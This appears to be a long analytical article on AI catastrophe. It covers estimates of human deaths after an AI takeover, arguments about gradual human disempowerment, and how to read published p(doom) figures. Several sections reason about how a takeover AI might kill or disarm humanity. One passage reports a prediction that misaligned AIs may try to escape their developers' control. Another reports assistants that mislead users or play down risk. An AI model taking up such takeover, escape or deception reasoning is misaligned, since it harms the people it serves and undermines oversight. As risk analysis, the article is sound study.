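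Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will spend a certain fraction of its resources on something however rich it is. Many people care in this way and would give a small part of their income to a cause without first working out what else the money could buy. His critics answered that this is a human quirk that a highly capable AI would be unlikely to have, since ignoring the size of what is at stake would make the AI worse at much else. Greenblatt thinks it is plausible that some of an advanced AI's preferences would not grow in proportion to its resources. The argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of its resources depends heavily on who is right, since that fraction could still be an enormous amount.

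Lastly, an AI that had some preference for humans might satisfy it better with something other than living humans. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation. Another reader compared this to a child whose wish for a pet is satisfied by a soft toy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who want to preserve nature might, if they had the technology, remove the parasites that eat animals alive, because they also dislike suffering. Similarly, an AI that liked humans might alter them to suit its other preferences.

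They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", and list ways in which this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or give all animals nearly equal weight and build a paradise for nematode worms. Some of these outcomes kill everyone, but in others people live on under a ruler they can't remove. The list supports the forecast of a bad future better than the forecast of extinction. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents survival without power as the default outcome, and suggests that an AI that had decided to keep humans could provide for them very well with a small share of its resources.

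### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt describes his figures as guesses in a "pretty low-effort" set of notes. They are still useful because he gives a number for each step, so readers can change any that look wrong.

He begins with industrial expansion. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a weak motive to keep humans alive at 85%, and the chance that a weak motive fails for one of the reasons above at 20%. That gives a 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% chance of a sufficient motive. He then reduces the 20% to 15% because there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. He lowers the remaining 28% slightly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and ends with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.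 The 15% chance of extinction equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people, though he does not say he derived it that way.

The AI might also have a motive to kill people, or to change them so much that it would amount to killing them. Because humans feature heavily in training, an AI could end up with an odd aim that concerns them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and gives it a 4% chance of causing extinction.

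Greenblatt assigns the remaining 5% to the takeover itself, assuming that industrial expansion does not kill everyone. He expects this cause to kill about a quarter of humanity on average. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents might have to kill many of them to win, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. Greenblatt finds it somewhat reassuring that human coups often kill few people. A reader objected that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not need one. Greenblatt guesses that a nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, which is consistent with RAND's view that many people would survive.

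If the three causes are independent, humanity escapes all of them with probability

0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 78%,

which leaves about 22% for extinction. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. Independence matters less here than it did for safeguards. If the causes never occurred together, the total would be 24%, and if they overlapped completely it would be 15%. An AI with no concern for people would probably be both more careless in its industry and more ruthless in its takeover, so some overlap is likely.

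For expected deaths, Greenblatt assumes that an average of 35% of people die in the futures where humanity survives. The total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%,

or about half. This is an average over very different futures, in some of which everyone dies and in others almost nobody does.

His definitions affect the result. He counts only deaths of people alive at the time of the takeover, and he allows 300 years for extinction to follow. He does not count uploading people as killing them if they agree to it or would be content with it on reflection. His figure for extinction would be somewhat higher if only biological humans counted as survivors. He says treating uploads without informed consent as deaths would not change it much.

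The table shows the effect of changing two inputs, the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone and the chance that the takeover does. The 4% for active motives and the 35% for deaths short of extinction are unchanged. The middle two rows assume that an AI with no motive to spare people always kills them, in line with Greenblatt's view.

| Assumption | Extinction from industrial expansion | Extinction from the takeover itself | Extinction in total | Expected deaths |
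|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures | 15% | 5% | 22% | 50% |
| 35% chance of a motive (no trade) | 65% | 5% | 68% | 79% |
| 15% chance of a motive | 85% | 5% | 86% | 91% |
| A more lethal takeover | 15% | 30% | 43% | 63% |

The second row uses Greenblatt's later figure of 35% for the chance that an AI would itself care about humans, and leaves out trade. Someone who shares his view of training but finds acausal trade and alien buyers unconvincing would expect extinction in about two out of three takeovers. The third row follows a reader on Redwood Research's blog who found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but couldn't put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any reason, above 10 to 15%. Changing that input nearly quadruples the risk of extinction. The 30% in the last row is an invented figure for someone who thinks an AI would fear human resistance enough to kill everyone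 early.

In the same later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and of the chance of something effectively like extinction to about 25%. If the 25% refers to industrial expansion alone, as the context suggests, the total chance of such an outcome becomes 32% and expected deaths rise to 56% of humanity.

### A reader who expects 89% of people to die

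One of the readers who commented on Greenblatt's essay put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. His starting figures covered all futures, including those without a takeover. He gave 29% to outright extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8% to a superintelligence that kills between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to one that kills fewer than 1%. He didn't show how he got from there to 89%, but the figure comes out if takeovers make up the first two groups and about half of humanity dies in the second:

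(29% × 1 + 8% × 0.5) / 37% ≈ 89%.

On this reading, almost no takeover leaves more than 99% of people alive, though Greenblatt takes that possibility seriously. The largest group includes futures in which a few people survive, so the 89% is not a probability of extinction.

His main argument was that people who saw that the oceans were going to boil would resist desperately, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them that had nothing to do with resources. To avoid this, the AI would have to disarm humanity without much bloodshed, which might be slower and riskier than killing. An AI that cared only a billionth as much about people as about everything else would not make that effort. This is a serious objection to relying on weak motives, and Greenblatt concedes the general point that a very small motive would do little to reduce deaths from the takeover itself. The objection is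 weaker if the AI gains complete control before anyone realizes there is something to resist.

The reader also argued that outcomes in which about half of humanity dies are improbable, and compared them to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle let only some of the passengers survive. The comparison is a reason to expect takeovers to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. It doesn't show which is more common, and Greenblatt's average of 50% is compatible with every takeover doing one or the other.

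### The premises in dispute

Both sides agree that a completely indifferent AI with effectively all power would probably kill everyone, and that it could spare people using a minute fraction of its resources. They disagree about whether training would leave it with some concern for living humans, and whether it would still act on that concern with whole galaxies at stake. They also disagree about whether other agents would offer it something in exchange for sparing humans, and how many people would die before the AI was secure. In 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* traced the exchange between Soares, Christiano and Yudkowsky and found it unresolved. No one in this debate reports an experiment that directly tests any of these premises.

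It would be hard to design a test of whether an AI would spare humanity. A researcher could ask a current model whether it would give up a galaxy to save the Earth, but the answer might mean little. One reader pointed out that a preference strong enough to decide one quick choice may not last through a long plan, because every step gives the AI another chance to choose differently. In a hypothetical case, an AI that was 99% likely to stand by its decision at each step would have less than a 1% chance of still standing by it after 500 steps.

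## How humans could lose control without a takeover

Humans could lose their power without AI systems seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI one task at a time, because AI does the work better or more cheaply. Eventually people have little influence over the institutions that shape their lives. This could happen without any AI system planning it or deceiving anyone, and without a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

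### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because no society has ever existed without it.

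In the US, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer earns money by working for an employer. If AI did all these jobs, including the customer's, the wages would stop, and companies would have less reason to produce what the former workers want.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that treats its population too badly risks its soldiers refusing orders or letting others overthrow it. Automated police and soldiers would reduce that risk, and automated surveillance might detect a protest early enough to stop it.

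Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful an ideology could become. AI systems could write, spread and respond to cultural material by themselves, so an ideology could keep spreading even while it harmed every human. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example of machines helping to transmit culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly.

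Competition encourages replacing people with AI in all three areas. A company that insists on human checks is slower than a rival that doesn't, and copying an AI system is much quicker than training an expert. Employers must also follow wage, tax and safety rules for people, and few similar rules exist for AI. Once workers expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, which makes people even less useful.

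### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

A hypothetical country raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on what people earn and spend. A strike that stopped a quarter of all human work for a year would cost the treasury about $20 billion, so the government has to take strikers seriously. It also has a financial reason to run good schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax.

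Now suppose AI takes over most of the work and revenue rises to $300 billion. Companies that run on AI pay $288 billion of this, and human work brings in the other $12 billion. The same strike would now cost $3 billion, or 1% of revenue. If a company that paid a third of the corporate total threatened to move abroad, the government could lose $96 billion, or 32% of revenue. The government would have more money to spend on its citizens than before, but it would lose very little if it ignored them.

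Citizens can still vote, so the government might pay everyone a generous income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then fund its citizens instead of being funded by them, so a voter who objected to a policy would depend on the government for next month's rent. If the government had also automated its police and army, officials who wanted to ignore an election result would need few people to help them.

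The closest real examples are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. Their governments can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and their citizens have less reason to take part in politics. They support the mechanism but don't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so a fully automated state might leave its citizens with much less power than any of them does.

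Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can make one another worse as well as correct one another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly lobby for lighter regulation and pay for publicity that makes handing decisions to AI seem normal, then use the extra profits to lobby again. Attempts to help can also backfire. If the economy stops serving people, the state could replace their lost wages with a universal income, but they would then rely on the state at a time when it has less reason to care about them. A state that policed AI-made culture on people's behalf would gain power over what they learn about the state.

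### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the **decisive** hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, for example because a superintelligence pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. Under the **accumulative** hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many AI systems gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

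Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals can easily hack household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

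The slow decline Kasirzadeh describes ends in a crash that everyone would notice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that the economy could keep growing while people lost their say in it. Regulators who watched for failing grids and unstable markets might see the crash coming, but they could miss a loss of influence if the grids and markets kept working.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent. People who depend little on the failing networks would still have a good chance of surviving. Her scenario is therefore a better argument for a severe collapse than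 for one without recovery.

### Past automation, ownership and votes

Machines have been replacing human work for more than two centuries, while people in general have become richer and, in many countries, gained the vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different, because earlier machines did narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. A calculator does the sums, but somebody still has to know which sums to do. If AI could do that and nearly everything else, displaced workers would have little other work to move into. Early wage gains could also be misleading. In their simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

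The argument that past automation is a poor guide to AI's effects depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything. If some necessary work still required people, those people would keep some bargaining power, and past automation would remain a reasonable guide.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people who lose their wages wouldn't necessarily lose their income, because humans would still own companies, land and machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, developers could make more copies until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. He adds that people with most of the money would also have most of the influence over culture, because AI would produce it for them.

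Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's observation that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also need a state to enforce their rights. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't rebuild lost savings from wages, as a worker can.

Votes can also stop determining what governments do. The British king still appoints prime ministers and approves laws, but he doesn't choose either. Legislators who relied on AI to draft bills, explain existing law and predict the effects of a policy might similarly approve decisions they had not really made. But English kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed, which suggests that people with power would notice they were losing it and fight back.

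Davidson accepts that ownership would protect only the small fraction of people who own substantial assets, and he expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. He guesses that every human losing power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Most people might notice little difference between rule by a few dozen humans and rule by AI systems. However, human rulers could still decide to share their power, which no human could do in a world run entirely by AI.

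### Whether people would stop it in time

Davidson also thinks leaders would see the danger coming. If developers had solved alignment, the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers where their policies would lead. Only a few dozen people would have to agree on a change, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Because the problem would develop slowly, he argues, people could respond as it appeared, with better understanding and tools than today.

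Kulveit and colleagues argue that each AI system can do what it was built to do while society as a whole gradually moves toward an outcome nobody wanted. A company's AI pursues profit and a defence ministry's AI pursues military strength, but neither is meant to preserve human influence in general. An adviser may warn a minister that automating the army is dangerous in the long run, and the minister may do it anyway because a rival country is doing it.

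A slow change can also be harder to notice. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It adds that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

Davidson himself gives a good account of how warnings could fail. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and people who gain an advantage by using AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Most of these people would rather not hear that they are squandering humanity's future, so companies sell them assistants that play down the risk, even though truthful AI remains available. The people who insist on truthful AI deploy less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy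 shrinks.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as societies noticing what is happening, arguing about it and organizing against it. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI alone to cause major social conflict, which could redirect or reverse the trends that these scenarios assume.

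Neither paper estimates how strong resistance would be, so the criticism of their confidence is fair. But Kasirzadeh does describe citizens who oppose surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how automated policing could defeat protests. Whether resistance succeeded would probably depend on when it started, because a general strike puts much less pressure on employers once they no longer need workers.

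### Delegation and loss of control

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that people are leaving more and more choices to AI, even about whom an army kills. Such delegation may be dangerous, but as Sienicki and Sienicki note, it doesn't disempower people who can still reverse it. Officers who could stop using their targeting software tomorrow have only delegated, but if switching it off would make them lose the war, they have lost much of their control, even though their legal powers are the same.

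The most detailed evidence from 2026 is about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it.

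Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers didn't know why, but a change in who sends feedback could explain it. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average. This gives some support to Davidson's scenario, in which people prefer assistants that don't serve them well.

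Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did next. They did not measure whether governments or employers had become less responsive to people, which can happen even when people make excellent personal decisions. To track this wider problem, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these figures would show how much people had delegated, but researchers would still have to find out whether people could take the decisions back.

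### Whether a partial loss can stay partial

Suppose humans own 99% of all capital, AI systems own 1%, and every investment returns 20% a year. People spend half of their returns, while AI systems reinvest all of theirs. Human wealth then grows by 10% a year and AI wealth by 20%, so AI systems own half of all capital after about 53 years. People would be roughly 150 times richer by then. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, because people remain rich but lose their share of economic influence.

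In this invented example, a 50% tax on the AI systems' returns would cut their growth to 10% and keep the human share at 99% while the tax lasted. A partial loss can therefore be stable if people keep enough political power to enforce the tax.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such measures would last. Every limit on AI reduces profit or military strength somewhat, and the larger the loss, the stronger the incentive to evade the limit. A country that kept humans in charge might fall behind one that didn't, so the strongest economies could end up being those where people had the least power. The researchers expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and think even that would depend on international coordination.

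A government could prevent the drift in the example by forbidding AI systems to own anything, and Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership as a possible measure. The opposite approach would be to negotiate rights with AI systems. *Consider granting AIs freedom* predicts that misaligned AI systems may try to escape their developers' control, or ask for legal freedoms such as the right to own property, sign contracts and sue. An AI that could pursue its aims lawfully would have less reason to escape or seize power, and it might want courts that protected everyone's property. Younger, stronger people could take retirees' assets but generally don't. However, young people expect to grow old themselves, and AI systems would have no such reason to protect humans. Property rights would also let AI systems build up the wealth that erodes human influence in the example, so the bargain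 would need a tax or a cap on ownership that they couldn't later repeal.

Another approach is to reserve certain decisions for people, such as going to war or changing the constitution. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and requiring that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. Reserving a decision preserves control only if people can reject the AI's recommendation and cope with the consequences. Davidson warns that it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from AI that is well aligned and more competent than humans. People who accept his point could still keep the right to take control back, but they would need a way to judge when to use it.

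The loss becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to take back control. They would have to want control, know how to run society without the existing AI systems, survive the transition, and overcome any opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes several developments that threaten these conditions. AI-made culture could persuade people that they are better off without power, and skills could disappear once nobody trained for jobs that AI does. Food and electricity might depend on the systems people wanted to replace, and automated security forces could stop a revolt before it began.

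People could probably relearn lost skills if they had time and records, but an automated army that maintained itself and answered to no human would be much harder to remove. To be permanent, the loss of control would also have to be worldwide, because a country that kept its own army and industry might be able to help the others recover.

### From disempowerment to extinction

People without power could live well for a very long time, so losing power isn't enough to cause extinction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. If a household spent 15% of its income on food, and its income doubled while the price of food rose tenfold, the same food would take 75% of its income. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that serve human customers if other business paid better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway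 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive.

Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts the chance of human extinction through gradual loss of control at 50%, in addition to other risks from AI. He expects the cause to be pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. If this happens, he thinks the last humans will most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

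High prices alone would not kill everyone. They would harm people who buy their food, but subsistence farmers could still eat unless someone took or ruined their land, and shareholders in AI companies might get richer. Anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why property rights would fail everywhere, or how pollution or war would reach the people who could still feed themselves. Pollution is the most plausible way, because people can't avoid breathing polluted air, which machines could tolerate.

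After a takeover, an AI could keep humanity alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. This is less reassuring without a takeover, because in a competitive economy nobody decides for everyone whether to set those resources aside. A company that left land or clean air for people would give up growth while its rivals expanded. Governments could prevent this by reserving farmland and energy for people and making every company obey the same limits. For extinction to happen this way, every government would have to lose the ability to enforce such limits or stop caring whether its people survived.

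## What published probability estimates measure

Readers can interpret a published probability of catastrophe from AI only if they know which outcome it refers to, what period it covers and what the forecaster assumed would happen first. News reports often leave out at least one of these. During 2026, a figure of about 10% appeared for three different outcomes. It referred to extinction or disempowerment in a survey of AI researchers and a study of language models, to the deaths of a tenth of humanity in a forecasting panel's results, and to extinction in remarks by well-known scientists.

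### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

The question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general version of the question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in the 2023 survey.

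The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, doubled between the two surveys, although the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until the person in the middle switches to 10%. In 2024, 1,489 people answered across all three versions of the question. Their mean answer was 18.2%, and 51% of them gave at least 10%. If one in fifty had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that the typical researcher had become twice as worried.

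AI Impacts assigns the versions at random to test whether the wording changes the answers, and it does. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median answer was 10% for the version about human inability to control AI and 5% for the other two. But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but random assignment makes it unlikely that one group happened to be more pessimistic. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

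Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that her team deliberately made the question broader than extinction, to include any future that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people were still alive. Each answer is therefore only an upper limit on that person's probability of extinction. Grace suspects that extinction accounts for a small share of the probability given, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes and AI researchers seem to worry about those more often. Every respondent also answered a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", but extinction is only an example there, so those answers don't give a separate probability for it either.

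Headlines have tended to mention only extinction, although the survey question also covered disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes outlet after outlet reporting in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

Two smaller polls from late 2026 also combine extinction with other outcomes. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the probability at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little was known to give a figure. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused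 by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Such a catastrophe could be far less severe than either outcome in the AI Impacts question.

### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked about extinction separately in a 2022 tournament. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions about world events. The median expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.4%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* later reported that the tournament had put extinction near 3%, which was only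 the experts' figure.

The experts' median probability of extinction is a quarter of their median probability of a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a fifth. These ratios are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of the individual ratios. But they suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people. Both thought that most such catastrophes would leave survivors. Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. Even excluding answers of zero, the middle 90% of extinction forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%.

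The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them again about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, this time under two scenarios for AI progress. By 2030, AI is no more than a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

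None of these is the expert's overall probability, which also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If someone thought there was a 25% chance of the rapid scenario and a 75% chance of the slow one, and accepted the panel's figures for 2100, the total would be

25% × 10% + 75% × 2% = 4%.

(The 25% is invented, and the sum leaves out anything between the two scenarios.) A reader who saw only the 10% would think the experts were more than twice as worried as that.

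A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people, would be the deadliest event in history, but the other 7.5 billion might still govern themselves. Other studies use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. IDM describes a panel of 272 experts, run by two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. This is compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 1% or less by the same date, because the institute's threshold for deaths is 830 times as high and financial losses don't count toward it.

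The superforecasters gave low probabilities of extinction, but they still think AI is likely to cause serious harm. In the 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. That was higher than the experts' 62%, even though the superforecasters had been far more optimistic than the experts about extinction four years earlier.

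### Christiano's figures for takeover and death

Paul Christiano separated several outcomes in a 2023 essay called *My views on "doom"*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. Dividing the second by the first gives the conditional probability:

11% / 22% = 50%.

This means that a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing most people. Christiano's chance of extinction after a takeover could be anywhere below that, because "most humans" could mean 4.2 billion people, with nearly as many left alive. Greenblatt later estimated the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%.

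The two figures also cover different periods. The 11% covers deaths within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 22% has no deadline, and 7 points of it are for a later takeover by systems that earlier AI has built. If all the deaths counted in the 11% came from the other 15 points, the probability of such deaths given one of those earlier takeovers would be 11/15, or 73%.

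Christiano gave a further 9% chance that most humans would die around the same time for reasons other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. So his p(doom) in 2023 could be 11% if "doom" meant mass death from a takeover, 20% if it meant mass death from any cause in that period, 22% if it meant a takeover, or 46% if it meant an irreversibly worse future.

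In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers. Loss of control is closer to takeover than to extinction, and he may expect it sooner than he did in 2023. He didn't give a number, so we can't tell whether his 22% estimate had gone up.

### Personal estimates of extinction

The best-known estimates from 2026 are of the probability that everyone dies. Evan Hubinger put this at more than 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving his own opinion, not Anthropic's, and considers the risk from current models low. He was worried about superintelligence, which he said researchers had no plan to align.

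Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the technology behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports this figure along with his remark that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton was accepting the figure as plausible, which is a weaker claim than having calculated it.

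Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Both spoke in video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, summarized in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. That article and the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) both report Irving's estimate without a deadline. Klainerman also cites a researcher who put the chance at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or slowdown. Someone could agree with that figure and still expect humanity to survive if they thought governments would step in.

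Two similar estimates can reflect very different views if one has no deadline. If Nanda meant 10% over all future time, he could be much less worried about the next decade than Hubinger. Converting an estimate from one period to another requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while the superforecasters' 0.4% between 2022 and 2100 would be about 0.005% a year, some 200 times lower. But Hubinger might expect most of the danger to come when superintelligence first appears. Extending his annual rate to 2100 would give a 54% chance of extinction, which he has not claimed.

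Two people can also reach the same number for different reasons. Suppose that only a superintelligence could kill everyone. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that one arrives this decade, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if it does, arrives at 10%. So does a forecaster who is sure that one will arrive this decade but sees only a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Klainerman, a mathematician, mostly disputes that a superintelligence will arrive. He argues that current systems improve parts of themselves under human direction, which is very different from self-sustaining improvement. If he is right, both forecasters would have to lower their estimates of the chance that one arrives. Evidence that AI systems were reliably well behaved would affect only their estimates of the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone if one arrives.

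The table sorts the main estimates by outcome. Where it gives no condition, the forecasters were not asked to assume one.

| Source or forecaster | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | None | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | None | 10% (median) |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | No limit | None | 22% |
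| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die because of a takeover | Ten years from powerful AI | None | 11% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | None | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Slow progress | Experts 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Rapid progress | Experts 10% |
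| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction (under 5,000 people left) | By 2100 | None | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | None | At least 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | None | About 50% |

### Who gives the estimates

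When 90% of the people invited to a survey don't reply, the result depends on whether they think like those who do. Grace gives several reasons to think that worried researchers did not distort the AI Impacts results much. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and only about a tenth of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about these effects gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the 5% figure, but it doesn't tell us what nonrespondents would have said. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

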